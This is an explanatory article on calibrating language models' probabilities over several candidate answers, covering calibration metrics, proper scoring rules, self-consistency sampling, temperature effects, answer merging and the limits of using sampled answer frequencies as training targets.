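# Training language models to give calibrated probabilities over several answers from their own sampled answer frequencies

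## What it means for a model's answer probabilities to be calibrated

A language model can answer a question with a single answer or with several, each with a probability. Asked which city was the seat of Australia's federal government in 1920, it might answer Melbourne 0.60, Canberra 0.30 and Sydney 0.10. (Melbourne is right. Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927.) Such a list helps only if the reader can trust its probabilities, and the usual test of that is calibration. For example, if the model is calibrated, about 60% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.60 are correct. Testing this takes many questions, since the result on any one of them can't show whether the model is calibrated.

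One way to teach a model to give such probabilities is to train it on its own answer frequencies. Because a language model's output is partly random, a developer can ask it for the capital of Australia a hundred times and get different answers. Each response is a trace, a chain of reasoning that ends in a final answer. Suppose 60 traces end in Melbourne, 30 in Canberra and 10 in Sydney. These shares are the answer frequencies, and together they form the question's sampled answer distribution. The developer then trains the model to report that distribution, or a corrected version of it, in a single reply. Computing the raw shares requires no answer key, but they may not match the model's accuracy. Across questions whose traces split 60/30/10, the most frequent answer may be correct far more or far less than 60% of the time.

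### Top answer, each answer, whole list

For a forecaster that spreads probability over several answers, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, separate three definitions. Write $S_j$ for the probability given to answer $j$, and $Y$ for the correct answer. Top-answer calibration looks only at the most probable answer, $\hat Y$:

$$P(Y=\hat Y \mid S_{\hat Y}=\alpha)=\alpha$$

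Per-answer calibration applies the same test to every answer on the list, including the unlikely ones:

$$P(Y=i \mid S_i=s)=s$$

Whole-list calibration requires that, among all questions that receive exactly the same list of probabilities $(s_1,\dots,s_K)$, answer $i$ is correct a fraction $s_i$ of the time, for every $i$.

A model can be calibrated under one definition and badly miscalibrated under another. In a hypothetical set of twenty questions, ten hard and ten easier, a model always lists three answers, one of them correct.

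| Questions | | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hard | probability reported | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| | times correct | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 easier | probability reported | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| | times correct | 8 | 0 | 2 |

This model's top answers are perfectly calibrated, since those given 0.60 are right six times in ten and those given 0.80 are right eight times in ten. Its second answers are right much less often than their probabilities imply. Those given 0.30 are right one time in ten, and those given 0.15 are never right. Its third answers are right more often than their probabilities imply. The model is therefore not calibrated per answer, so it is not calibrated over the whole list either.

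How much calibration beyond the top answer matters depends on how someone uses the probabilities. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle's camera that assigns 0.9 to "no creature" and the remaining 0.1 to either a person or an animal. A top-answer test treats the two outputs as identical, though a driver might act on them differently. The paper also constructs a classifier that passes both the top-answer and the per-answer test but whose full lists of probabilities are wrong. It produces six lists equally often, each a different ordering of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The first class is never correct when the list is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and is correct 20% of the time when the list is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). These average to 10%, which matches the probability given to the first class even though neither list is accurate.

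Researchers can check whole-list calibration directly only when there are few classes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) puts the practical limit at about four or five, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that telling a calibrated forecaster from a badly miscalibrated one takes a number of examples exponential in the number of classes. Experiments therefore report calibration for the top answer or for each answer separately, and a claim that a model's "distribution" is calibrated usually rests on one of these measures.

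The standard per-answer test follows one class across many inputs. This works for a species of iris, but not for an answer to an open question, such as "Melbourne", which is a candidate on only one question. The practical substitute is to pool all listed answers that have the same probability, whatever their text. If the probabilities in every list sum to one and every list contains the correct answer, the average probability over all pooled answers must equal the fraction that are correct (both are one third in the table above). The pooled test can then show that a model's probabilities are too extreme or too flat, but not that they are too high overall.

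### Error, ranking and the forecaster who always says 70%

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by probability, takes the gap between average probability and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the top answers in the table, both gaps are zero, so ECE is 0. All sixty listed answers fall into six bins of ten, one for each reported value, with gaps of 0, 0.20, 0.20, 0, 0.15 and 0.15, so ECE is 0.117. The model and questions are the same in both calculations, so an ECE is hard to interpret without knowing which answers it includes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE also depends on binning choices that papers rarely justify.

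A worse defect is that ECE can be 0 even when a model's probabilities don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. Suppose a second model gives the same top answers but assigns each one a probability of 0.70. It is right on 14 of 20 questions, which is 70%, so its ECE is also 0. Something similar happened when Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trained a model on a calibration loss alone. The model drifted toward random guessing among four options, with near-zero ECE and 25% accuracy.

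The 70% forecaster lacks discrimination, which AUROC measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The table's top answers include 14 correct and 6 wrong, which makes 84 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 32 pairs and ties in 40, so AUROC is (32 + 20)/84, or 0.62. The 70% forecaster ties on every pair and scores 0.50. The first model's AUROC rises to 0.75 over all sixty listed answers, mostly because third-place answers are easy to rank below first-place ones, so AUROC also depends on which answers are included. It depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged.

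The Brier score responds to both properties. For one question with several answers it is the sum of squared errors over the list,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}(s_j-y_j)^2,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. It runs from 0 to 2, lower being better; many papers use a two-outcome version, scored on a single answer, that runs from 0 to 1. A hard question in the table costs 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26 when the first answer is right and 1.26 when the third is. The average over all twenty is 0.493. The next table sets this beside two other forecasters who list the same answers in the same order. One attaches the overall averages, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, to every question. The other reports the true frequencies for hard and easier questions separately. Log-loss, in the fourth column, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

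| Forecaster | ECE, top answer | ECE, all answers | Brier score | Log-loss | AUROC, top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.117 | 0.493 | 0.948 | 0.62 |
| Same list every time | 0 | 0 | 0.445 | 0.746 | 0.50 |
| True frequencies | 0 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.699 | 0.62 |

The constant, uninformative forecaster beats the original model. Separating hard from easy questions improves the Brier score by only 0.015 here, while putting the runner-up in the wrong place worsens it by 0.063. When only the top answer is scored, using the two-outcome version, the original model does better (0.20 against 0.21). A training method that aims at the whole list can therefore look good or bad depending on whether the experimenter scored the list or only its first entry.

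### Proper scoring rules and the loss used in fine-tuning

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the correct answer is $j$ with probability $q_j$, the expected score of a report $s$ is

$$\sum_j (s_j-q_j)^2+\Bigl(1-\sum_j q_j^2\Bigr).$$

The second part does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when $s = q$. By contrast, a rule that scores the report by the probability it places on the correct answer has expected value $\sum_j q_j s_j$. The forecaster maximizes this by putting 100% on the most likely answer, no matter how doubtful that answer is.

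Log-loss is proper too, and machine learning uses it everywhere under the name of cross-entropy. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its internal weights step by step to lower a loss. With a target $t$ over the possible answers, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_j t_j \log s_j .$$

Ordinary fine-tuning sets the target to 1 for the reference answer and 0 for everything else, so the loss reduces to the log-loss of the table. Training on these targets can still teach graded probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that if the correct answers across a population of similar cases split 80/20/0, then (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) minimizes the average loss, even though each example names only one answer. But a model that can memorize its training questions can get a lower loss on them by assigning probability 1 to each reference answer.

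A soft target replaces the 1 and the 0s with a spread such as 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the loss is lowest when the model's output equals that spread. This guarantees only that a perfectly trained model matches the target, so if the sampled shares are wrong, the model reproduces the error. Scoring rules can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Brier-based rewards led to good calibration and that rewarding correctness alone led to the most overconfidence.

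### Option probabilities and stated confidence

A tester can get a model's answer probabilities in two ways. The first, for multiple-choice questions, is to take the probability the model assigns to each of the tokens A, B, C and D as its next token, and divide each by the sum of all four. The tester can get these option probabilities without asking the model to state them, but needs access to the model's internal outputs.

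Dividing each letter's probability by the sum over all the letters hides how likely the model is to answer with a letter at all. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) splits the probability of a reply into two factors: the probability of answering in a given format (opening with a letter, say, instead of "Let's think step by step"), and the probability of a particular answer within that format. Models trained only to predict text put little total probability on the letters until the prompt contains a few worked examples. Without the division, their uncertainty about how to begin the reply looks like uncertainty about the answer.

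In an early paper on calibrating a model over a set of candidate answers, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues scored each candidate by the probability of its full text under T5, BART and GPT-2, normalized over the candidates. The resulting probabilities were poorly calibrated, with most near 0 or 1. For a question about what process yields oxygen and sugar, T5 gave "respiration" 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00. They then fine-tuned with cross-entropy over the candidates alone, which raises the correct answer's probability relative to the other candidates rather than to all possible text. On the same question, this changed the probabilities to 0.14 for "respiration" and 0.83 for "photosynthesis".

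Their work also showed why the method works less well when answers are longer than a letter. On a question about a character's mood, the correct answer "devoted" had probability 0.04, and the near-synonym "dedicated" had 0.94. Length also lowers an answer's probability, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, even though the model may give that answer in some wording every time. Taking the tenth root gives 0.9, but that is an average per token, not the probability that the model gives that answer. One answer's probability is also split among its wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", an example from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The relevant probability is the sum over every wording with the same meaning. No one can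 list all those wordings, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling replies and merging equivalent ones. As a diagnostic, Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-on modules to output the merged distribution directly from the question, which is close to the training idea described at the start.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes out, such as "80%" or "very likely". It works for answers of any length, and anyone can read it. Because the model generates it as ordinary text, it need not match the option probabilities, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that either can be well calibrated while the other is poorly calibrated. Probabilities stated for several answers also need not sum to one. Stated confidence depends on framing too. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed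 models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as a user's suggestion. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

### What preference training does to calibration

Pre-training on large text collections produces a base model. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example conversations and on human preferences. To collect preferences, people compare two replies, and training makes the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this using a reward learned from the comparisons, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the comparisons directly.

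He et al. compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their chat-tuned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven multiple-choice tasks. Every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped the base models but barely improved the tuned ones.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of preference-trained models to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, an aligned model tends to favor it by more than 70%. This carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. In four preference-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, top-answer ECE was between 0.14 and 0.20. Fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers reduced it to between 0.02 and 0.07 and slightly raised accuracy. But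 per-answer error fell much less, and on that measure temperature scaling, a far simpler method that flattens all probabilities by one fitted factor, did better than the fine-tuning on the same kind of questions for all four models.

It is less clear which training stage harms calibration. Nakkiran et al. followed one series of models built on Mistral-7B and found it still fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning but badly miscalibrated after DPO. They argue that this is expected because cross-entropy is a proper loss and the DPO objective is not. He et al., however, found that confidence also rose during supervised fine-tuning. The findings may be compatible, since Nakkiran et al. measured sampled answers and He et al. measured the probabilities of answer letters, on different models. Still, they leave doubt about whether a proper loss alone protects a model's calibration.

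Recent open models also lose calibration after instruction tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. ECE computed from option probabilities was 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.11 to 0.42 for the tuned models in their normal chat format, while accuracy rose by about five points on average. The paper describes these figures as covering all four options, but they look more like figures for the top answer alone, because a model that is 58% accurate and nearly certain every time has an ECE of about 0.42 on its top answer and about half that across all four options.

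Stated percentages also got worse, with errors rising from 0.17–0.52 before tuning to 0.41–0.71 after. The experimenters asked about each option separately, and a model that claimed 100% for all four would score 0.75, so some of the tuned models came close to giving every option full confidence. The two sets of numbers are on different scales, so they can't be used to tell which way of reporting is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier work in which stated confidence was sometimes the better calibrated of the two for tuned models.

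Less public evidence is available on the calibration of the largest commercial systems. OpenAI's GPT-4 report documented the effect of RLHF on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

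## How repeated sampling produces an answer distribution

A developer who wants a sampled answer distribution sends the model the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation so that earlier replies can't influence later ones. The developer first fixes the sampling settings, above all the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each token is. A program then finds the final answer in each of the N traces, groups answers that mean the same thing, counts each group and divides by N. Suppose 100 traces on a four-option question give these counts:

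| Final answer | Traces | Answer frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 0.62 |
| B | 27 | 0.27 |
| C | 8 | 0.08 |
| D | 3 | 0.03 |

The procedure comes from self-consistency, a method for making models more accurate. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, sampling 40 traces per question and returning the most frequent answer. Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark this way, compared with 56.5% using greedy decoding, in which the model writes one reply and always chooses the most probable next token. On the question above, self-consistency returns A and discards the other counts, which training on answer frequencies keeps.

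### The probability that the counts estimate

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer, and $a$ the answer. The model's overall probability of answering $a$ is

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,z).$$

Each term is the chance of the reasoning times the chance of the answer given that reasoning. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, explain self-consistency as a way of estimating which answers have the largest sums. In a toy version of the example, the model can reason in only three ways:

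| Line of reasoning | Chance of this reasoning | Chance of answering A after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.62. A real model can write too many traces to list, so the developer samples some and estimates the sum from them.

The option probabilities after one trace are a poor substitute for repeated sampling. In the toy case, they give A 0.95, 0.10 or 0.20, depending on the trace, and never 0.62. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked how the probabilities change during a trace by stopping it at several points, sampling many continuations from each point and counting the answers. In one example, the answer 12 leads early on, and 18 then overtakes it. To capture every answer the model might reach, sampling has to start from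 the question, before the model has begun any line of reasoning.

Each sampled trace should count equally, because sampling already produces more probable traces more often. Weighting the traces by their probability as well in effect squares it. Suppose 60 different traces, each with probability 0.01, end in A, and a single trace with probability 0.40 ends in B. The true shares are 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, but the weighted count would give B about 96%. When Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's traces by its full probability, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.4% to 59.9%. Weighting by average probability per token made almost no difference (74.1%), because the averages were nearly the same for every trace.

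Full trace probabilities favor short traces, just as they favor short answers. In an example from *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, by Richardson, Feng and colleagues, a model considering whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car wrote a three-step argument for "no" and a two-step argument for "yes". The steps toward "no" were slightly more probable on average, 0.93 against 0.92, but multiplying the step probabilities gave 0.79 for "no" and 0.85 for "yes".

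### Counting answers or averaging probabilities

The count in the example is the estimator

$$\hat p_{\text{count}}(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_i=a],$$

where the bracket is 1 if trace $i$ ends in $a$ and 0 otherwise. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can instead stop each trace just before its final answer, read off the option probabilities at that point and average them:

$$\hat p_{\text{avg}}(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(a\mid x,z_i).$$

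Both estimators are right on average, but averaging is usually less noisy. For an answer with true share $p$, the variance that one trace contributes to the count splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}_z\bigl[P(a\mid x,z)\bigr]+\mathbb E_z\bigl[P(a\mid x,z)\,(1-P(a\mid x,z))\bigr].$$

Part of the variance comes from differences between reasoning traces, and the rest comes from drawing a single answer at random once the reasoning is finished. Averaging the answer probabilities across traces removes the second part because no answer is drawn. In the toy case, the variance of 0.236 splits into 0.164 from the reasoning and 0.072 from the draw, so averaging over 100 traces is about as precise as counting answers over 144.

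Averaging improves less on counting when the reasoning states the answer. If a trace has concluded "so it must be B", the probability of B at the next step is close to 1, and averaging gives nearly the same result as counting. The benefit therefore depends on where the developer cuts the trace. Averaging also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and the developer must compute the option probabilities at the same temperature as the traces, or the two methods will estimate different distributions. For free-form answers, averaging would require adding up the probabilities of every wording of an answer, so counting is the practical choice.

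### How many traces it takes

If the traces are independent, the standard error of a counted frequency is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the answer's true share and $N$ is the number of traces. A developer needs four times as many traces to halve the error. A small sample may also miss rare answers entirely. The chance of never seeing a given answer is $(1-p)^N$.

| Traces | Standard error when the true share is 0.70 | Chance of missing an answer whose true share is 0.05 |
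|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.102 | 36% |
| 40 | 0.072 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | practically 0 |

Answer frequencies for a single question are still quite uncertain after 100 traces. In the running example, A's frequency of 0.62 has a standard error of 0.049, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.72. For D, with 3 traces, the same calculation gives an interval that extends below zero. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, warn of this problem for shares near 0 or 1 and mention the Wilson interval as an alternative, which for D runs from about 0.01 to 0.08. They chose 100 replies per question to measure how often a model is right. By their worst-case formula, a 95% margin of ±0.10 takes 97 replies and ±0.05 takes 385.

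Small samples also exaggerate the share of the most frequent answer. If a model gives two answers equally often, ten traces usually don't split evenly, and the leading answer's share averages 0.62. With 100 traces, it averages 0.54. The frequency of any answer chosen in advance is still correct on average, so this bias affects only methods that pick the most frequent answer and then report its share. A target that covers every answer avoids the bias.

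### What temperature changes

Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each of these probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to one. Temperatures below 1 favor the likeliest tokens, and temperatures above 1 flatten the differences. If the example's frequencies came from temperature 1, and temperature acted directly on final answers, the distribution would change like this:

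| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The correct answer is the same in every row. If A is right on 62% of questions like this one, a probability of 0.83 is too high and 0.45 is too low. The sampling temperature therefore helps define the training target, so two developers who train the same model on frequencies from different temperatures teach it different probabilities.

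Temperature acts on every token of the reasoning, so answer frequencies need not follow this pattern, and even the most frequent answer can change. Wang and colleagues asked PaLM about a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 40 miles as the distance between the stops, while sampling at temperature 0.7 produced the correct answer, 25, most often. As the temperature falls toward zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, so the frequency of 40 would rise toward 100%.

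Yang and colleagues measured the effect of temperature by lowering it for three open models. Average accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the three, answered 65.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly at temperature 1 and 65.7% at 0.25. The share of correct replies to individual questions changed more, with a root-mean-square change of 0.14, though sampling error accounts for some of that. The targets for particular questions can therefore change even when average accuracy stays about the same.

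Many developers also exclude improbable tokens. Wang and colleagues let PaLM choose only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Yang and colleagues restricted Qwen3-8B to the most probable tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. An answer the model can reach only through an excluded token has a frequency of zero, however many traces the developer samples.

### Deciding which answers are the same

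Option letters need no merging, and simple rules handle most numbers. Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is" in math problems and the whole string after it in commonsense questions. Other rules can ignore capitalization and currency signs or treat 18 and 18.00 as equal. Arzhantsev and colleagues graded competition math answers with software that compares expressions symbolically. The same kind of software can also match equal sampled answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5.

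Answers in full sentences have to be compared by meaning. One tool for this is an entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other. Checking only one direction could merge "Melbourne" with "a city in Victoria", since the first implies the second. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar developed this idea in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), where they cluster sampled responses by meaning. According to *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), they then add up the probabilities of the sentences in each cluster. Counting the responses in each cluster instead gives answer frequencies.

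A developer can also prompt a language model to judge whether two answers match. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (2024) lists prompted models and entailment models among the tools for comparing sampled responses, along with scores for shared word sequences and similarity of meaning. Similarity scores are harder to use for counting because someone has to choose the cutoff above which two answers count as the same. Any pairwise comparison can also be inconsistent. A judge might match answer X with Y and Y with Z, but not X with Z, and then the groups depend on the order of the comparisons.

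Merging errors can change the target more than sampling error does. Suppose A were a free-form answer with three wordings, which appeared in 25, 20 and 17 traces. If the merging rule failed to match them, B, with 27 traces, would become the most frequent answer, and the distribution would look far less certain than it should. If the rule wrongly merged B into A, A's frequency would rise from 0.62 to 0.89. Drawing more samples would not fix either error. Arzhantsev and colleagues point out that the failure to match equivalent answers is worst for programs and proofs, where the same solution can take many forms.

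The developer must also decide how to treat traces that give no usable answer, for instance because they reach a length limit. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a similar choice for single claims in long texts. An entailment model checks each claim against other sampled texts, and the confidence is the share of samples that support it. The denominator can include all samples or only those that support or contradict the claim. If six samples out of ten support a claim, one contradicts it and three don't mention it, its confidence is 0.60 by the first formula and 0.86 by the second. Likewise, if A has 62 traces and 10 of the 100 never finish, A's frequency is 0.62 with the unfinished traces included and 0.69 without them. Leaving them out assumes that their answers would have split the same way as the rest, which is doubtful if the longest traces are those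 in which the model has trouble reaching an answer.

### Agreement as confidence without any training

A developer can use the sampled answer distribution to measure confidence without training the model on it. The simplest measure is the share of the most frequent answer, which is 0.62 in the example. Another is that answer's lead over the runner-up, which is 0.35. A third uses entropy, which is high when the traces spread evenly over the answers. Rescaling the entropy so that 1 means complete agreement and 0 means an even split over four options gives 0.31. All three measures fall as disagreement grows, but only the first directly estimates how likely the model is to give the most frequent answer.

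Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose with the share of traces that agreed on the most common answer. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested three measures of agreement on nine reasoning datasets with open and closed models. Agreement gave lower calibration error than existing methods that adjust a model's confidence after training. Larger models, larger samples and written reasoning improved calibration, while instruction tuning made it harder.

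Yang and colleagues tested agreement against a different standard, the share of 100 replies that were correct. They measured agreement as the share of 5, 10 or 20 traces that gave the most frequent answer. They also asked each model to state, before answering, how likely it was to get the question right. The table gives some of their results as Brier scores, here the average squared gap between confidence and the share of correct replies. SimpleQA consists of hard factual questions and MATH-500 of competition math problems.

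| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Agreement, 5 traces | Agreement, 20 traces | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 94% | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 79% | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 3% | 0.202 | 0.152 | 0.467 |
| gpt-oss-20b, SimpleQA | 4% | 0.091 | 0.052 | 0.189 |
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 65% | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.120 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 96% | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.019 |

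With 20 traces, agreement did better than untrained stated confidence in 19 of the 21 tested combinations of model and benchmark. This is good evidence that agreement contains useful information, but it doesn't show that an answer with 62% agreement has a 62% chance of being right. When the most frequent answer is correct, its share of the replies is also the share of correct replies, so the gap between the two is small whether agreement is 40% or 95%. Large gaps arise when the most frequent answer is wrong.

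That happens often on SimpleQA. Qwen3-8B's score of 0.152 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.39 between agreement and accuracy, while assigning 3% to every question would score about 0.03 or better. Sampling more traces can't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model produces the wrong answer. On TriviaQA and MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's scores got slightly worse when the number of traces increased from 5 to 20.

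### What the sampling costs

Each trace takes as much computation as a full reply, so measuring agreement over 20 traces takes about 20 times as much computation per question. Jawad and Caragea (2026) write in *CaliDist* that a stable measure usually requires 10 to 40 runs of the model. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 traces, but they only needed to identify the most frequent answer, and estimating the shares of less frequent answers takes more traces. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 replies per question from models of up to about 20 billion parameters and needed up to 24 hours per benchmark on a single GPU.

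A developer who uses the frequencies as training targets only has to collect the samples once. Sampling 100 replies to each of 5,000 training questions takes 500,000 replies. A system that instead samples 20 replies to every user question generates 19 extra each time, so it would reach 500,000 extra replies after about 26,000 questions. This comparison leaves out the compute used for training. In 2022, Wang and colleagues suggested using self-consistency to generate fine-tuning data for a model that then answers in a single run, though they aimed to improve accuracy, not to produce calibrated probabilities.

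## When answer frequency differs from the chance of being right

In the running example, A's answer frequency is 0.62. Whether A has a 62% chance of being right depends on how often answers with that frequency are correct on other questions. Raw frequencies are calibrated if, for every value $f$, answers with frequency $f$ are correct a fraction $f$ of the time.

Sampling can't test this condition, because the counts would be the same whichever option was correct. Suppose from here on that the correct answer is B, which only 27 traces reached. This one case doesn't violate the condition, which implies that 38% of answers with a frequency of 0.62 are wrong.

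Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why a base model might meet the condition without being trained to. If the model gives its most frequent answer 70% of the time on some group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, shifting probability away from it would lower the cross-entropy loss. Pre-training tends to find such improvements when they are easy to learn. But to make this shift, the model must be able to predict, before it writes its first token, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible when the model answers directly, but less so when the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written. The paper fully proves only one step of this argument.

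Its experiments fit the prediction. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any answer style. This is a problem for targets built from traces, because traces involve reasoning and usually come from instruction-tuned models.

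### The same mistake in most traces

Frequencies mislead most when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 sampled answers match it in meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models grow, a larger share of their errors is therefore self-consistent.

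Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the entropy of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The second figure is almost inevitable, because a unanimous error has the lowest possible entropy, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. The result for a classifier that reads the model's internal activations is more informative, because the classifier doesn't measure agreement. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.92 on inconsistent errors to 0.79 on self-consistent ones.

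Reasoning appears to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the weights stayed the same. He sampled eight answers per problem and measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ the number that give wrong answer $a$. In the running example, the 73 wrong traces split into 62, 8 and 3, so $C$ is 0.73. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised the average from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition math and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

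The index rose with reasoning in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. Because reasoning makes the models more accurate, the two modes get different problems wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both made at least two errors. The index again rose in all nine combinations that had enough such problems. Several of the individual differences are within sampling error and only two models were tested, so the main evidence is that the differences all go in the same direction. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The answer most samples agree on can therefore be right more often overall, even though agreement is more misleading on the questions a model gets wrong.

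Althoubi cites Ding (2026), who found that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. Part of the agreement seems to have come from the position of the options, because shuffling them cut the accuracy of the most frequent answer from 0.50 to 0.29. The exact numbers are uncertain because students submitted the runs and nobody recorded the model versions.

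Training can make the problem worse by sharpening the distribution, much as lowering the temperature does. Rewarding only correct answers encourages this sharpening, as does the improper scoring rule described earlier. Such training often improves accuracy too, but the most common answer's frequency can rise faster than accuracy does.

### Three targets from the same traces

A developer can turn the 100 traces into three training targets. The agreement target is the full list of frequencies. The accuracy target is the share of traces that are correct, which is 0.27 because B is correct. The corrected-frequency target replaces an answer's frequency with how often answers of similar frequency were correct on other questions. If answers with a frequency near 0.62 were correct only 45% of the time, A's target is 0.45.

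| Target | Value in the example | What it needs | What it teaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.62, 0.27, 0.08, 0.03 | Traces only | How often the model gives each answer | Repeated mistakes receive high confidence |
| Accuracy | 0.27 | The correct answer to every training question | How likely a new attempt is to succeed | It doesn't identify the right answer |
| Corrected frequency | About 0.45 for A | Correct answers to a separate set of questions | How often answers with this frequency are right | It treats all answers with the same frequency alike |

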